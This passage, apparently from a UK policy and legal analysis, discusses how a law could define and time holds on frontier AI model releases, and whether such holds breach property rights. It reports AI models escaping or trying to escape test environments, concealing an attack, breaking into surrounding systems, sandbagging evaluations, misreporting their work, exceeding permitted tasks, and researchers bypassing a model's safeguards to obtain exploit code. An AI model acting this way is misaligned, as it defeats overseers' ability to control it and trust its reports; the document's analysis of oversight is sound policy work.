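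The regulator would have more success with companies that offer the model as a service. Lautier reports that Large 4 needs four data-centre processors even when compressed to the size Mistral recommends, so most British users will probably rent access from a cloud provider. A UK law could stop those providers from offering the model during a review. This would reduce casual misuse, but an attacker could rent the same processors in another country, and Stock has promised a family of smaller models, including one for laptops. Only the developer's own government can reliably prevent publication. SCL reports that the committee wants ministers to publish, within three months, negotiating objectives for the UK's 2027 G20 presidency that include cooperation on high-risk releases.

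### When the danger comes before release

A definition based on supply to a third party would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal evaluation. The agents also took steps to conceal it, as Rough notes. According to Stock, Mistral's Large 4 also tried to go beyond its test environment, but Mistral had expected this and prevented it.

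Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If that is right, the agents were more dangerous during the evaluation than they would have been when used by customers, at least in this respect. Testers often switch safeguards off to learn what a model can do without them. When OpenAI recreated the conditions in a simulation without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the simulation itself.

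A release hold could even make this problem worse. While the regulator reviewed a model, the developer would keep it in-house and probably run more tests, some without safeguards. It could also use the model to help build the next one.

Release is still the right trigger for rules on misuse by outsiders, who can't misuse a model before they have access to it unless they steal it. But the risk of a model breaking out of a test needs rules that apply during development. The law could require the developer to tell the regulator when an evaluation result passes a set threshold, and to stop any work that doesn't meet published standards for isolation and monitoring. OpenAI did roughly this voluntarily on 7 August. Such a pause is also easier to justify than a total ban, because the developer can resume work as soon as its test environment is secure.

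UK officials couldn't enter an American data centre at will to check that a model was being tested securely. However, the MHRA, the UK's medicines regulator, inspects foreign factories that make medicines for the UK market. The law could similarly require a developer to show, before offering a model in the UK, that it had tested the model securely. This would come too late to stop the model from escaping during testing, but it would give the developer a commercial reason to prevent an escape.

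### A candidate definition

A bill could say that a developer releases a frontier model each time it, or a company acting with its agreement:

- gives anyone outside its corporate group access to the model, if the service has UK users, except for evaluation by a limited number of people under a plan filed with the regulator;
- publishes the weights, or gives them to someone who is free to pass them on, if people in the UK can obtain them; or
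- materially changes access to a released model or the model itself, by opening it to a wider class of users, connecting it to tools that the last assessment didn't cover, weakening a safeguard that the assessment relied on, or exceeding a set gain on a published test of dangerous capabilities since the last reviewed version.

Clearance for one release would not cover the next. For Astra, the definition would apply on 3 September if any of the selected organisations were in the UK, again when ordinary subscribers got access, and again when OpenAI extended the advanced hacking features. For Large 4, it would apply to the preview and separately to the weights. The developer could include several planned stages in one notice to avoid a separate wait for each.

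A developer could abuse the exception for evaluation by calling its first thousand customers "testers", so the bill would need to limit the number of testers. Because of the words "corporate group", a technology company with 100,000 employees could also give all of them a model without this counting as a release. A developer that let someone steal its weights would not have released them either, so the law would need separate security duties.

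The list of material changes would also go out of date. It depends on published tests, and a new model may be dangerous in a way that nobody has thought to test. Developers might disagree with the regulator about what counts as a new tool, since they connect models to new software almost every week. The regulator could issue guidance with examples, but it would have to revise it often.

Test scores are also a weak trigger because a model may be able to underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected when instructed to, though the company's other evaluations found it better behaved than its predecessor. If a future model did the same without being instructed, its scores could stay below the threshold for a new notice while its real abilities went well past it.

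## How long a hold could last

A bill that defines a release must also set how long the developer has to wait. Under the UK's existing regimes, the basic waiting period ranges from one week to a year, and officials can often extend it. The table converts each period into calendar weeks, ignoring bank holidays.

| Regime | Basic period | Weeks | Longest extension | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
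| Merger control | 40 working days, then an in-depth review | 8, then 24 | 8 more, plus pauses for late information; the order keeping the companies apart has no fixed end | The deal can go ahead unless an order is in force |
| Mergers by designated digital firms | 10 working days | 2 | None, but an order can follow | The deal can go ahead |
| National security screening (17 areas) | 30 working days | 6 | 15 more, then as long as the buyer agrees to | The purchase stays unapproved |
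| Medicines | 210 days | 30 | Nine months or more while the company answers questions | The medicine stays off the market |
| New financial firms | Six months | 26 | 26 more if the application is incomplete | The firm stays unauthorised |
| Buyers of financial firms | 60 working days | 12 | 6 more | The purchase is normally approved |
| Temporary financial product rules | Up to 12 months | 52 | None | The rule lapses |
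| Suspension notices, 1987 Act | Up to six months | 26 | A new notice, if a prosecution or forfeiture case is under way | Sales resume |
| Emergency medicines orders | Up to three months | 13 | Renewable | The order lapses |
| Large subsidies | 5 working days after a report | 1 | About 6 in total | The subsidy can go ahead |
| Public contracts | 8 working days | 1.6 | Until a court decides, if a losing bidder sues | The public body can sign |

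### What starts and stops the clock

Many of these reviews take longer than the periods in the table because officials influence when those periods start. In national security screening, the period starts only once officials accept the buyer's notice. The CMA's order against Facebook was in force for months before the first review period started.

A stop-the-clock rule suspends the deadline, usually while the authority waits for information. Without it, a developer could ignore a request for test records until the deadline passed. But if the authority can stop the clock whenever it likes, the deadline does little to limit how long a hold lasts.

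Suppose a UK regulator had 30 working days to review an AI model, under rules like those for national security screening. The hypothetical steps below follow a developer's filing of its notice.

| Step | Working days | Total so far | Days that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator checks the file and returns it as incomplete | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The developer adds the missing test results | 5 | 15 | 0 |
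| The regulator accepts the new file | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| The review begins | 15 | 40 | 15 |
| The developer runs extra tests (20 days) and the regulator checks its reply (5) | 25 | 65 | 15 |
| The review continues | 10 | 75 | 25 |
| The developer answers a follow-up question (10 days) and the regulator checks its reply (5) | 15 | 90 | 25 |
| The review ends | 5 | 95 | 30 |

The developer waits 95 working days, or 19 weeks, even though neither side has behaved badly and the regulator has met its 30-day deadline. The other 65 days don't count towards the deadline. The regulator spent 30 of them checking papers, and the developer spent 35 producing those papers. LetterOne's first 30-working-day period took even longer.

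Two rules would shorten this wait considerably. First, the regulator would have five working days to list everything missing from the file, and the clock would start automatically when the developer supplied it. Second, only the first request for information could stop the clock, for at most 20 working days, much as in the FCA's reviews of buyers. The same review would then take no more than 60 working days, or 12 weeks. But the regulator would have to ask its important questions together, which is hard if the result of one test raises a new question.

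The power to extend a review matters as much as the power to pause it. In national security screening, a buyer asked to agree to a final extension may have little freedom to refuse, because the minister could respond by blocking the deal.

A longstop is the date by which a hold must end, even if the review is unfinished. It is the only reliable protection against repeated pauses, because it is set in calendar time and requests for information don't extend it. The FCA's 12-month limit on temporary product rules works this way, but the three-month limit on emergency medicines orders doesn't, because ministers can renew the orders.

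### Subsidies and public contracts

Two shorter waits are useful because they delay a decision without requiring anyone's approval.

Under the Subsidy Control Act 2022, a public authority that plans to give certain large or sensitive subsidies must first ask the CMA for a report. The CMA examines whether the authority has properly assessed the subsidy's effects, and normally reports within 30 working days of accepting the request. The authority must then wait five working days before it pays. A minister can extend this cooling-off period to a maximum of about six weeks if the CMA has found serious deficiencies. The report is only advice, so the authority can still give the subsidy afterwards.

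An AI law could copy this by making a developer wait a week after receiving AISI's test results. If the results were worrying, the company's directors would have to take them into account when deciding whether to launch, and ministers would have a week to talk to them. The wait would be a very small burden for a careful developer. However, a developer that disagreed with AISI could wait out the week and launch anyway, so the approach is unsuitable for open-weight releases unless a regulator can also step in.

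For most large contracts, the Procurement Act 2023 requires a public body to wait eight working days between announcing the winner and signing. If a losing bidder starts a claim and notifies the body within that time, the body can't sign until the court lifts the restriction or the case ends. When deciding whether to lift the restriction, the court considers the public interest and whether damages would be an adequate remedy, among other things.

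For AI, the regulator could start the case. It would have a short automatic wait in which to apply to a judge, and applying would extend the hold until the judge ruled. A court, rather than the regulator, would then decide whether the regulator's evidence justified a long hold. But the judge would have to act much faster than the court did in FTDI Holding's case. Parliament also shouldn't let rival developers bring these claims, as losing bidders can, because they could delay a competitor's launch just by suing.

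### Whether silence should count as approval

Under deemed approval, a model is approved if the regulator misses its deadline. The main argument for this rule is that it makes the regulator, which can prevent delays, bear their consequences. If a model instead stays on hold until the regulator decides, a regulator with too few testers can let files pile up at developers' expense. A developer could ask a court to order a decision, but by the time the developer won, the launch might have lost much of its value. Deemed approval would also make it riskier for ministers to underfund the regulator, because they would share the blame for any model it let through.

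The argument against letting a hold expire automatically is that an ordinary staffing problem could put the public at risk. Three developers might file in the same fortnight, or two experienced testers might leave for better-paid jobs. If one of the delayed models was unusually good at attacking computer networks, it could be released without anyone having decided that this was acceptable.

With 20 frontier releases a year, even a regulator that missed only 1% of its deadlines would let one model through by default every five years on average. The late decisions would probably include many of the hardest cases, because models with alarming or ambiguous results take longest to review. When a deadline was close, the regulator could also protect itself by refusing the application or asking unnecessary questions to stop the clock. The deadline would then not get models released any sooner.

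The evidence from existing regimes doesn't show that deemed approval is needed, since the FCA is about as punctual without it and the MHRA eventually cleared its backlog without it. Deemed approval still seems worth the risk for closed models, which the regulator can suspend later, but much less so for open-weight models.

### Testing time and the changing lead

A hold must last long enough for testers to learn something useful. In the weeks before Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to get past its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes "multiple weeks" of similar work on the company's own model.

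Staffing affects these times a good deal. Ten full-time testers would take five weeks to do 2,000 hours of testing, while 50 would take one week. A regulator might also need longer than the developers' accounts suggest, because some of the people doing this work had helped build the models. Governments also face pressure to allow less time. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that the White House postponed signing its June 2026 executive order over worries about American competitiveness, then cut the period for voluntary testing from 90 days to 30.

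Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the lead in capabilities changed hands about every seven weeks. At that pace, a model held for two weeks would often still be at or near the front when it launched. A model held for 21 weeks, the total of the fixed periods in national security screening, would launch after the lead had changed about three times.

A model that loses the lead still has value, because the new leader may be only slightly better and most customers won't switch every seven weeks. Some rivals are also further behind than others. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei puts US models generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 12-week hold on one American developer would therefore help its American rivals more than its Chinese ones, unless the regulator held the American rivals' models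 too.

The same finding weakens the case for long holds on public safety grounds. If a regulator holds one closed model for its hacking ability and a rival launches an equally capable one seven weeks later, attackers can try to misuse the rival's model instead. The hold then continues to protect the public only if the rival's model has better safeguards or faces the same review.

### Who held back models in 2026

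The US government has already suspended a frontier model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On the same day it gave a few trusted organisations Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to use for defending computer systems. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

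The department let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Access to Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The concern arose from a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that less capable models, including its competitors', could find the same flaws. It still trained a filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests.

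Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. But the letter to Anthropic contained no specific details of the concern, so the company had to work out what to fix.

The legal authority for the order was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds, a 2018 law on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department used the regulation to restrict foreigners everywhere. In three earlier opinions, the department's bureau had advised that using cloud software remotely was not an export. An essay on the Harvard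 Law Review blog similarly objects that the bureau has said potential access alone is not a "release" under the rules. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

For the UK, the case is evidence that a government can stop a closed model within hours and that a developer may be able to fix a specific problem within weeks. It is weaker evidence that a hold without a deadline will be short. This hold ended because the two sides negotiated a solution, and British customers had to wait for a foreign government to agree to it. Kessler said the department didn't need other departments' approval to send such a letter. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but argued for a transparent process set out in statute.

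OpenAI's next launch was slower too, although nobody ordered it to wait. On 26 June it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the administration wanted to approve access customer by customer. Such a request is hard to refuse when the same government has just switched off a competitor's model. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary route.

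OpenAI itself decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and no public body used a legal power. On 28 September OpenAI said it would not go ahead with the planned October launch. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

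Press reports differ on whether OpenAI cancelled the model's release or delayed it. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model, while *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes a delay. The difference would matter under a statutory hold, because the developer and its customers would need to know whether to expect a decision.

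Anthropic's restraint in November was also voluntary. It postponed training of its next model by six weeks and paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the training delay could last longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that outsiders can't see when training was due to start or when it actually starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. That is a fair criticism of relying on voluntary pauses, even if this one is sincere.

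### A clock for AI models

A UK law could combine the better features of these regimes in one timetable.

| Stage | Length | What the regulator must do to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial wait | 2 weeks from filing | Nothing |
| One extension | Up to 8 weeks | Give the developer written reasons based on evidence about this model |
| Pauses | Up to 4 weeks in total | Ask for specific information that only the developer can supply |
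| Longstop | 14 weeks from filing | Clear the release, attach conditions or prohibit it before this date |
| Renewal | Up to 4 weeks at a time | Produce important new evidence before the hold ends |

The exact lengths are a matter of judgement. The first two weeks match the wait for designated digital firms, and eight more weeks should give a reasonably staffed team time to investigate a worrying result. The period would start on the day of filing unless the regulator listed missing items within three working days. Counting in calendar weeks would let everyone know the final date from the start.

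If the regulator had not reached a decision, a closed model could launch after two weeks, or at the end of any extension. An open-weight model would have to wait for a decision, but only until the 14-week longstop, so a dangerous model could become public because the regulator was too slow. The law could reduce this risk by requiring the regulator to tell ministers at week ten about any undecided open-weight case, so that they could find more testers. Removing the longstop for open-weight models would be safer for the public, but it would let an understaffed regulator block publication indefinitely without deciding that a model was dangerous.

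A developer shouldn't be able to reach the longstop by refusing to answer questions. If it hadn't replied by the end of the four weeks of pauses, the regulator could treat its notice as withdrawn, and the developer would have to file again before releasing the model. The MHRA treats unanswered questions similarly.

Renewing a hold should require new evidence, and the term needs a strict definition or renewals would become routine. It should cover a second team getting past the safeguards, or a test showing that the final version is much more capable than the one the regulator first examined. A new interpretation of old results or a shortage of staff should not justify renewal.

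Anthropic is developing a scale with other companies for judging ways round a model's safeguards, and the regulator could use a similar scale when giving its reasons. The proposed scale would rate a technique on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Under the timetable above, a regulator that had stopped Fable 5 would have had to address those points by the end of the second week. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same things, the regulator would have struggled to justify the remaining four days.

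## Whether a delayed launch interferes with property rights

A regulator using the timetable above could stop a launch for 14 weeks, or longer with renewals. The developer might then ask a court to quash the hold as a breach of A1P1, the right to property. It would probably lose if the hold was short, but its chances would improve if the hold was prolonged, destroyed most of the value of something the developer already owned, or had a doubtful legal basis.

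A1P1 contains three rules. The first entitles every person and company to the peaceful enjoyment of their possessions. The second allows the state to deprive someone of a possession only in the public interest and under conditions set by law. The third allows the state to control how people use property in the general interest. The European Court of Human Rights regards the second and third rules as particular instances of the first, in a passage Lord Carnwath quoted in *R v Environment Agency* (2018), a UK Supreme Court case about salmon fishing usually known as Mott.

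A court hearing the developer's claim would ask in turn whether the developer has a possession, whether the hold takes that possession away or only controls its use, whether the power is lawful, and whether the hold strikes a fair balance between the public interest and the developer's.

### What the developer owns before launch

Whether a right counts as a "possession" under the Convention doesn't depend on how national law classifies it. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 1 of Protocol No. 1* (2025) gives patents, copyright, trade marks, business licences and internet domain names as examples. A developer's rights in an unreleased model would very likely qualify, though it is less obvious which rights those are. Copyright clearly protects the training code, because people wrote it, but it is unsettled whether it also covers the weights, which an automated process sets.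 The developer could instead rely on the weights' secrecy, because the Court of Appeal accepted in 2010, in a dispute over a waste contract, that valuable confidential information can be a possession.

Owning a model is different from owning a right to release it. Anheuser-Busch, the American brewer, applied in 1981 to register "Budweiser" as a trade mark in Portugal and eventually lost to a Czech rival. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Anheuser-Busch Inc. v. Portugal*, the first panel of judges decided that the application wasn't a possession, because the company could only hope to own the mark until registration was final. In *Anheuser-Busch v Portugal* (2007), the court's Grand Chamber decided that the application was a possession, partly because the company could sell or license it, but still found no breach of its property rights.

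A developer's application for clearance would be worth much less than a trade mark application. The developer couldn't sell its place in the regulator's queue, and filing first wouldn't stop a rival from releasing a similar model. A 2024 European Court of Human Rights decision about a Portuguese wind farm company is probably a closer comparison. The company's licence to run its turbines depended on a noise study it hadn't submitted, so the court found it had no possession.

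Under pre-clearance, a developer that hadn't yet satisfied the regulator would also have no right to launch that A1P1 could protect. A standstill order stops a launch that was lawful until then, so a developer subject to one has a slightly stronger position. Under either system, the developer could still argue that the law restricts what it can do with the model, which it owns.

### Signed contracts and hoped-for sales

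Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights (A1P1) protects income only if a company has already earned it or has an enforceable claim to it, which rules out most of what a developer loses from a delay. A1P1 also protects marketable goodwill, which is roughly the present value of the customers and reputation a business has built through its past work.

A dispute over solar panels shows what counts as interference with property rights. In October 2011 the UK government proposed to roughly halve the subsidy for new installations, with a cut-off date six weeks away. It never put the proposal into effect, and the courts ruled that doing so would have been unlawful. Nineteen companies claimed about £195 million, saying that many installations had by then been abandoned because of the proposal. The Court of Appeal's *Dept for Energy and Climate Change and Breyer Group PLC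 & oths* (2015), usually known as Breyer, sorts the leases of one of these companies, HomeSun, by how close they were to completion.

| HomeSun's leases in October 2011 | Possession? | Equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 5,703 sent to customers who had asked for one | No | Customers on a waiting list |
| 1,774 signed only by the customer | Not unless they were already binding | Orders the developer hasn't accepted |
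| 1,974 signed by both sides, with no panels working yet | Yes, at least on the assumed facts | Signed contracts to supply the new model |

HomeSun expected about 60% of the first group to become installations, and the companies argued that a buyer of the business would have paid something for them. The Court of Appeal agreed that this made economic sense but followed the Strasbourg court's distinction between goodwill and future income. It dismissed both the government's appeal and the companies' cross-appeal, according to New Law Journal's *Breyer Group plc and others v Department of Energy and Climate Change* (2015).

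Suppose a developer expects its new model to bring in £50 million from UK customers in six months: £5 million from signed contracts that name the model, £15 million from existing subscribers who use whichever model is newest, and £30 million from new customers. The income from signed contracts is the clearest part of a claim. The income from existing subscribers might count as lost goodwill if the developer could show that subscribers had left because of the delay, but many would keep using the older model. The income from new customers falls outside A1P1.

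Once the law allows a regulator to hold a release, careful developers will write contracts that take effect only if the regulator clears the model. Such contracts protect developers from customers suing over late delivery. They also weaken the developers' human rights claim, because a conditional right that lapses when the condition fails isn't a possession.

Under Breyer, a regulator's statements might also interfere with property rights before it makes an order. The court found that the government's proposal interfered with the signed contracts even though it had no legal effect, because it had an immediate practical effect on the companies, as the government intended. If a regulator publicly announced that it was likely to stop a launch, and customers cancelled their contracts, the interference might start with the announcement. The court added that a government can almost always justify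 consulting on a proposal, so a regulator need not stay silent, but it has reason to be careful about what it says.

### Why a hold is probably a control of use

The state normally has to pay compensation to avoid breaching A1P1 when it deprives an owner of property, but normally doesn't when it only controls how the owner uses it, even if the owner suffers serious financial loss. A developer would therefore want to argue that a hold is a deprivation.

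The case law makes it difficult to argue that a delayed launch deprives a developer of its property. In Tre Traktörer v Sweden (1989), officials revoked a restaurant's licence to serve alcohol because of irregularities in its accounts, and the restaurant closed almost at once. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that this damaged the value of the business, but treated it as a control on the use of property rather than a deprivation, because the company still had its lease and equipment, which it later sold.

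Tobacco companies made a similar argument against UK rules that required cigarette packs to be a standard drab colour, with the brand name in plain type and no logo, and lost in 2016. They said the rules amounted to taking away their trade marks. The High Court disagreed because the companies still owned the marks and could still print the brand names, and the Court of Appeal upheld its decision. Since a permanent ban on using a logo is a control of use, a temporary ban on releasing a model almost certainly is too.

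The same case makes it harder for a regulator to deny any interference, because the courts required the government to justify the tobacco rules even though the rules took away no one's ownership. That weakens an argument the regulator could make, that copyright lets a developer stop others from copying its work but doesn't promise that it may sell it, just as a drug company can own a patent on a medicine that the MHRA has refused to authorise.

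The closest precedent for delaying a model's release is perhaps a temporary fishing ban in Ireland. In 2008 the government stopped a company for months from collecting mussel seed in the harbour where it worked. Mussels take about two years to mature, so the company said it had none to sell in 2010. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the company's fishing permit was a possession and treated the ban as a restriction on the permit. In 2018 the court found no breach, even though the ban had cost the company much of a later year's income.

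Whether a delay counts as taking property or controlling it matters less than how heavily it burdens the owner. In Mott, the UK Supreme Court called the line between the two "neither clear-cut, nor crucial to the analysis".

### Whether the power is lawful

The government can't justify an unlawful interference with property, however much the public benefits. A minister who read an old statute too broadly in order to stop a dangerous launch could therefore lose in court before the judge considered the danger. The US order against Anthropic's Fable 5 shows how this might happen, because officials acting in a hurry relied on an export regulation that arguably didn't apply.

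People must also be able to find the law and foresee roughly how it will apply to them, and it must protect them against arbitrary decisions. If a bill let a regulator delay "any unsafe AI system", developers would struggle to foresee which models it covered. A bill that named the dangerous capabilities, published the thresholds and limited how long a delay could last would be much safer legally. Developers wouldn't need certainty about every case, but a secret threshold like the American one would invite a challenge.

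Protection against arbitrary decisions usually means that an independent court can examine the reasons for them. In Capital Bank v Bulgaria (2005), the central bank revoked a bank's licence because it considered the bank insolvent, and the Bulgarian courts treated that finding as binding. The Strasbourg court found a breach of A1P1 because the bank had no real opportunity to contest the insolvency finding. Tre Traktörer succeeded only on its right to a fair hearing, which was breached because no Swedish court could review the loss of its licence. An AI law that made AISI's test results binding on the courts would risk a similar breach.

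A regulator can keep some evidence secret. Lithuania refused on national security grounds to let two companies build a data centre, and its judges relied partly on classified files that the companies never saw. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found no breach of the companies' right to a fair hearing. It noted that the authorities' decision had explained the reasons fairly explicitly, including a shareholder's links to companies connected with Gazprom, the Russian energy group. A regulator delaying an AI model could probably withhold the exact method for bypassing the model's safeguards from the public, and perhaps some intelligence from the developer too. It would still have to tell the developer what kind of attack the model could help with and why the safeguards seemed inadequate.

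### How length and severity affect the balance

In Sporrong and Lönnroth v Sweden (1982), the Swedish authorities issued permits that allowed the city of Stockholm to expropriate several properties for redevelopment, and banned building on them in the meantime. The city never expropriated them. The permit lasted 23 years and the building ban 25 for one owner, and eight and 12 years for another. The owners could still sell in theory, but the Court of Appeal noted in Breyer that the practical effect mattered more than the legal one. The Strasbourg court found a breach, stressing that the owners could neither ask for a shorter period nor claim compensation.

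No plausible hold on a closed model would last anywhere near that long. However, land usually keeps its value during a dispute, while an AI model may be out of date within a year. The more useful lesson from Sporrong is that an owner should be able to ask for an early end to a restriction. A 14-week limit gives developers some protection, but a developer that fixes the problem in week five should be able to apply for release then.

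A severe restriction can also upset the balance even if it doesn't last for decades. Mr Mott had a lease to trap salmon in the Severn Estuary, where he said he caught about 600 fish a year, worth some £60,000. To protect salmon stocks, the Environment Agency limited him to 30 fish in 2012, then to 23 and 24 in the next two seasons. It had based the limit on the smallest catches by other fisheries, some of which, he said, were hobbies. The limit therefore barely affected some of those fisheries but removed at least 95% of the benefit of Mott's lease.

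The UK Supreme Court upheld the lower courts' finding that imposing the limits without compensation breached A1P1. The Agency had not considered how the limits would affect his livelihood, and he had borne far more of the burden than anyone else. Lord Carnwath stressed that the case was exceptional and that A1P1 gives "no general expectation of compensation". He also said that courts should give weight to an authority's assessment if the authority has properly considered the balance.

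The reasoning would favour a small developer over a large one. A hold that barely affected a large company could cause a start-up that had borrowed heavily to train its only model to lose almost everything. Lord Carnwath contrasted Mott with a Danish company that lost a claim over limits on digging peat from a rare bog. The company hadn't invested in production facilities for that bog and could get plenty of peat elsewhere, much as a large developer can sell its other models. A regulator should therefore ask each developer how a hold would affect it and record why the hold was still fair. That would take a few hours and remove one of the weaknesses that lost the Environment Agency its case.

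Mott also supports the distinction between challenging a statute and challenging a decision. Lord Carnwath discussed a canal owner who had received £19,000 a year for not developing fishing and boating, until Parliament introduced a system without such payments. The owner challenged the legislation as a whole and lost, whereas Mr Mott could rely on his own circumstances because he challenged decisions that applied to him.

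### Whether an overseas developer can claim

Most frontier developers are American, but they could still rely on A1P1 because the Convention protects everyone within a state's jurisdiction, whatever their nationality. Harvard Law School's *ECtHR on Trademark Protection* (2007) describes the claimant in the Budweiser case as an American beer producer, and the European Court of Human Rights considered its claim in full. The court has also considered a Turkish airline's claim over a leased aircraft that Ireland had impounded.

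The property doesn't always have to be in the country either. In 2024 the Strasbourg court accepted that the J. Paul Getty Trust, an American foundation, had an interest in an ancient statue that counted as a possession, although the statue was in California and Italy was trying to recover it. An American developer whose weights sit on servers in Texas could therefore probably complain about a UK order that stopped it serving British customers. It is less clear whether it could complain about sales lost in other countries. If the order covered only the UK and the developer chose to postpone the launch everywhere, the government would say that the developer's own decision caused the rest of the loss.

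The company whose property was affected by the delay would have to bring the claim. Shareholders usually can't sue over harm to a company, so an investor whose stake in OpenAI lost value would usually have to leave the case to OpenAI. Within a corporate group, the claimant should be the company that owns the weights or signed the contracts, which may not be the British subsidiary. A developer that was really an arm of a foreign government couldn't claim, because only individuals and non-governmental bodies can.

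Foreign owners may have a stronger claim to compensation. A1P1 requires any deprivation of property to comply with the general principles of international law, and Anheuser-Busch argued that these principles guarantee compensation when a state expropriates a foreigner's assets. This argument would help an American developer only if a court treated the delay as a deprivation, which is unlikely.

### Three holds compared

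Suppose first that a regulator uses a clear statutory power to hold back the release of a new closed model for 30 working days. The model and perhaps a few signed contracts are the developer's possessions, and the hold controls their use. Under Breyer, an interference can be too short to count, but six weeks may be too long for that exception when a different developer takes the lead about every seven weeks. A court would more likely find that there was an interference but that it was justified. The developer could still use the model internally, improve its safeguards and sell its older models. It would have a better case if the hold had made it miss a fixed delivery date, it had lost a large signed contract because the customer could then cancel, and the regulator had ignored this.

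A six-month hold on the same model would be much easier to challenge. The developer's best argument is that a formally temporary delay would cause a permanent loss. If the developer normally replaces its models after eight months, the hold would take up three-quarters of the model's selling life, which later clearance could not restore. Strasbourg judges look at a restriction's practical effect, as they did in Sporrong, so the developer would ask the court to treat months of a model's life like years of land ownership.

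The regulator's best reply is that most of this loss is sales the developer hoped to make, which A1P1 has never protected. The developer still owns the weights and everything it learned from training them, and can use both to build its next model. The Irish mussel company's claim failed even though a temporary ban had cost it much of a season's income.

The regulator would probably win against a large developer if it had given fresh reasons for each extension and the model was still dangerous. A developer with only one product could plausibly win, particularly if the regulator had spent part of the six months waiting for testers. Even then, the developer would have lost 75% of the model's UK sales, which is less than the 95% that Mott lost, and it might be selling the model abroad.

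An indefinite bar on publishing weights could cause a developer financial loss even if it planned to give them away, because developers of open-weight models can make money by hosting and customising them. The bar would also restrict the right to dispose of property, which the Strasbourg court has described as a traditional and fundamental part of owning it. The government could argue that weights intended for free release have no financial value to lose, but for these reasons that seems too simple. However, a developer that can still run the model as a closed service keeps much of the model's value, and the plain-packaging case shows that even a permanent restriction can be a control of use.

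The bar's weakness is that it has no end date. If open-weight models elsewhere catch up within months, a bar that was fair in January may protect nobody by December, because anyone could download an equally dangerous model. A court would then have good reason to find that the bar burdened the developer without benefiting the public. The law could avoid this by letting the developer apply for a fresh decision every six months, or as soon as a comparable model became freely available. Without this right, an indefinite bar would be the most vulnerable of the three to a property claim, although it might have the strongest safety case on the day it began.

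A developer might also rely on freedom of expression under Article 10 of the Convention, which protects companies as well as individuals. The Strasbourg court examines bans imposed before publication especially carefully, partly because news can quickly lose its value. The argument would be weak for a closed model, because the delay mainly stops the developer from selling a service. It would be stronger for published weights, which researchers study and build on. The government would reply that it was restricting a working tool and that the developer could still publish a paper about the model.

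## Whether a precautionary hold would be proportionate

If a hold interferes with a developer's property, a UK court must decide whether the public benefit justifies the interference, using a four-question proportionality test. Based on AISI's evidence on GPT-6 Astra, a regulator with the right statutory power could probably have barred the model for 30 working days from working unsupervised for UK customers. A complete ban on its UK release for the same period would have been harder to defend.

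### Bank Mellat and the four questions

Lord Reed set out the usual version of the test in Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2), a 2013 Supreme Court case about an Iranian bank. A court asks:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Is the measure rationally connected to that aim?
3. Could officials have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the aim?
4. Do the measure's effects on the people it restricts outweigh the importance of the aim, to the extent that the measure will help achieve it?

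A regulator can't justify a hold on an AI model's release just by describing how severe a cyberattack would be, if the hold would hardly make one less likely.

In October 2009 the Treasury ordered every financial firm in the UK to stop dealing with Bank Mellat because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The order lasted a year. According to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013), the bank estimated its lost revenue at about $25 million a year and could not withdraw €183 million deposited with its part-owned subsidiary in London. UK Human Rights Blog (2013) notes that the bank had unknowingly served clients linked to weapons, despite careful procedures.

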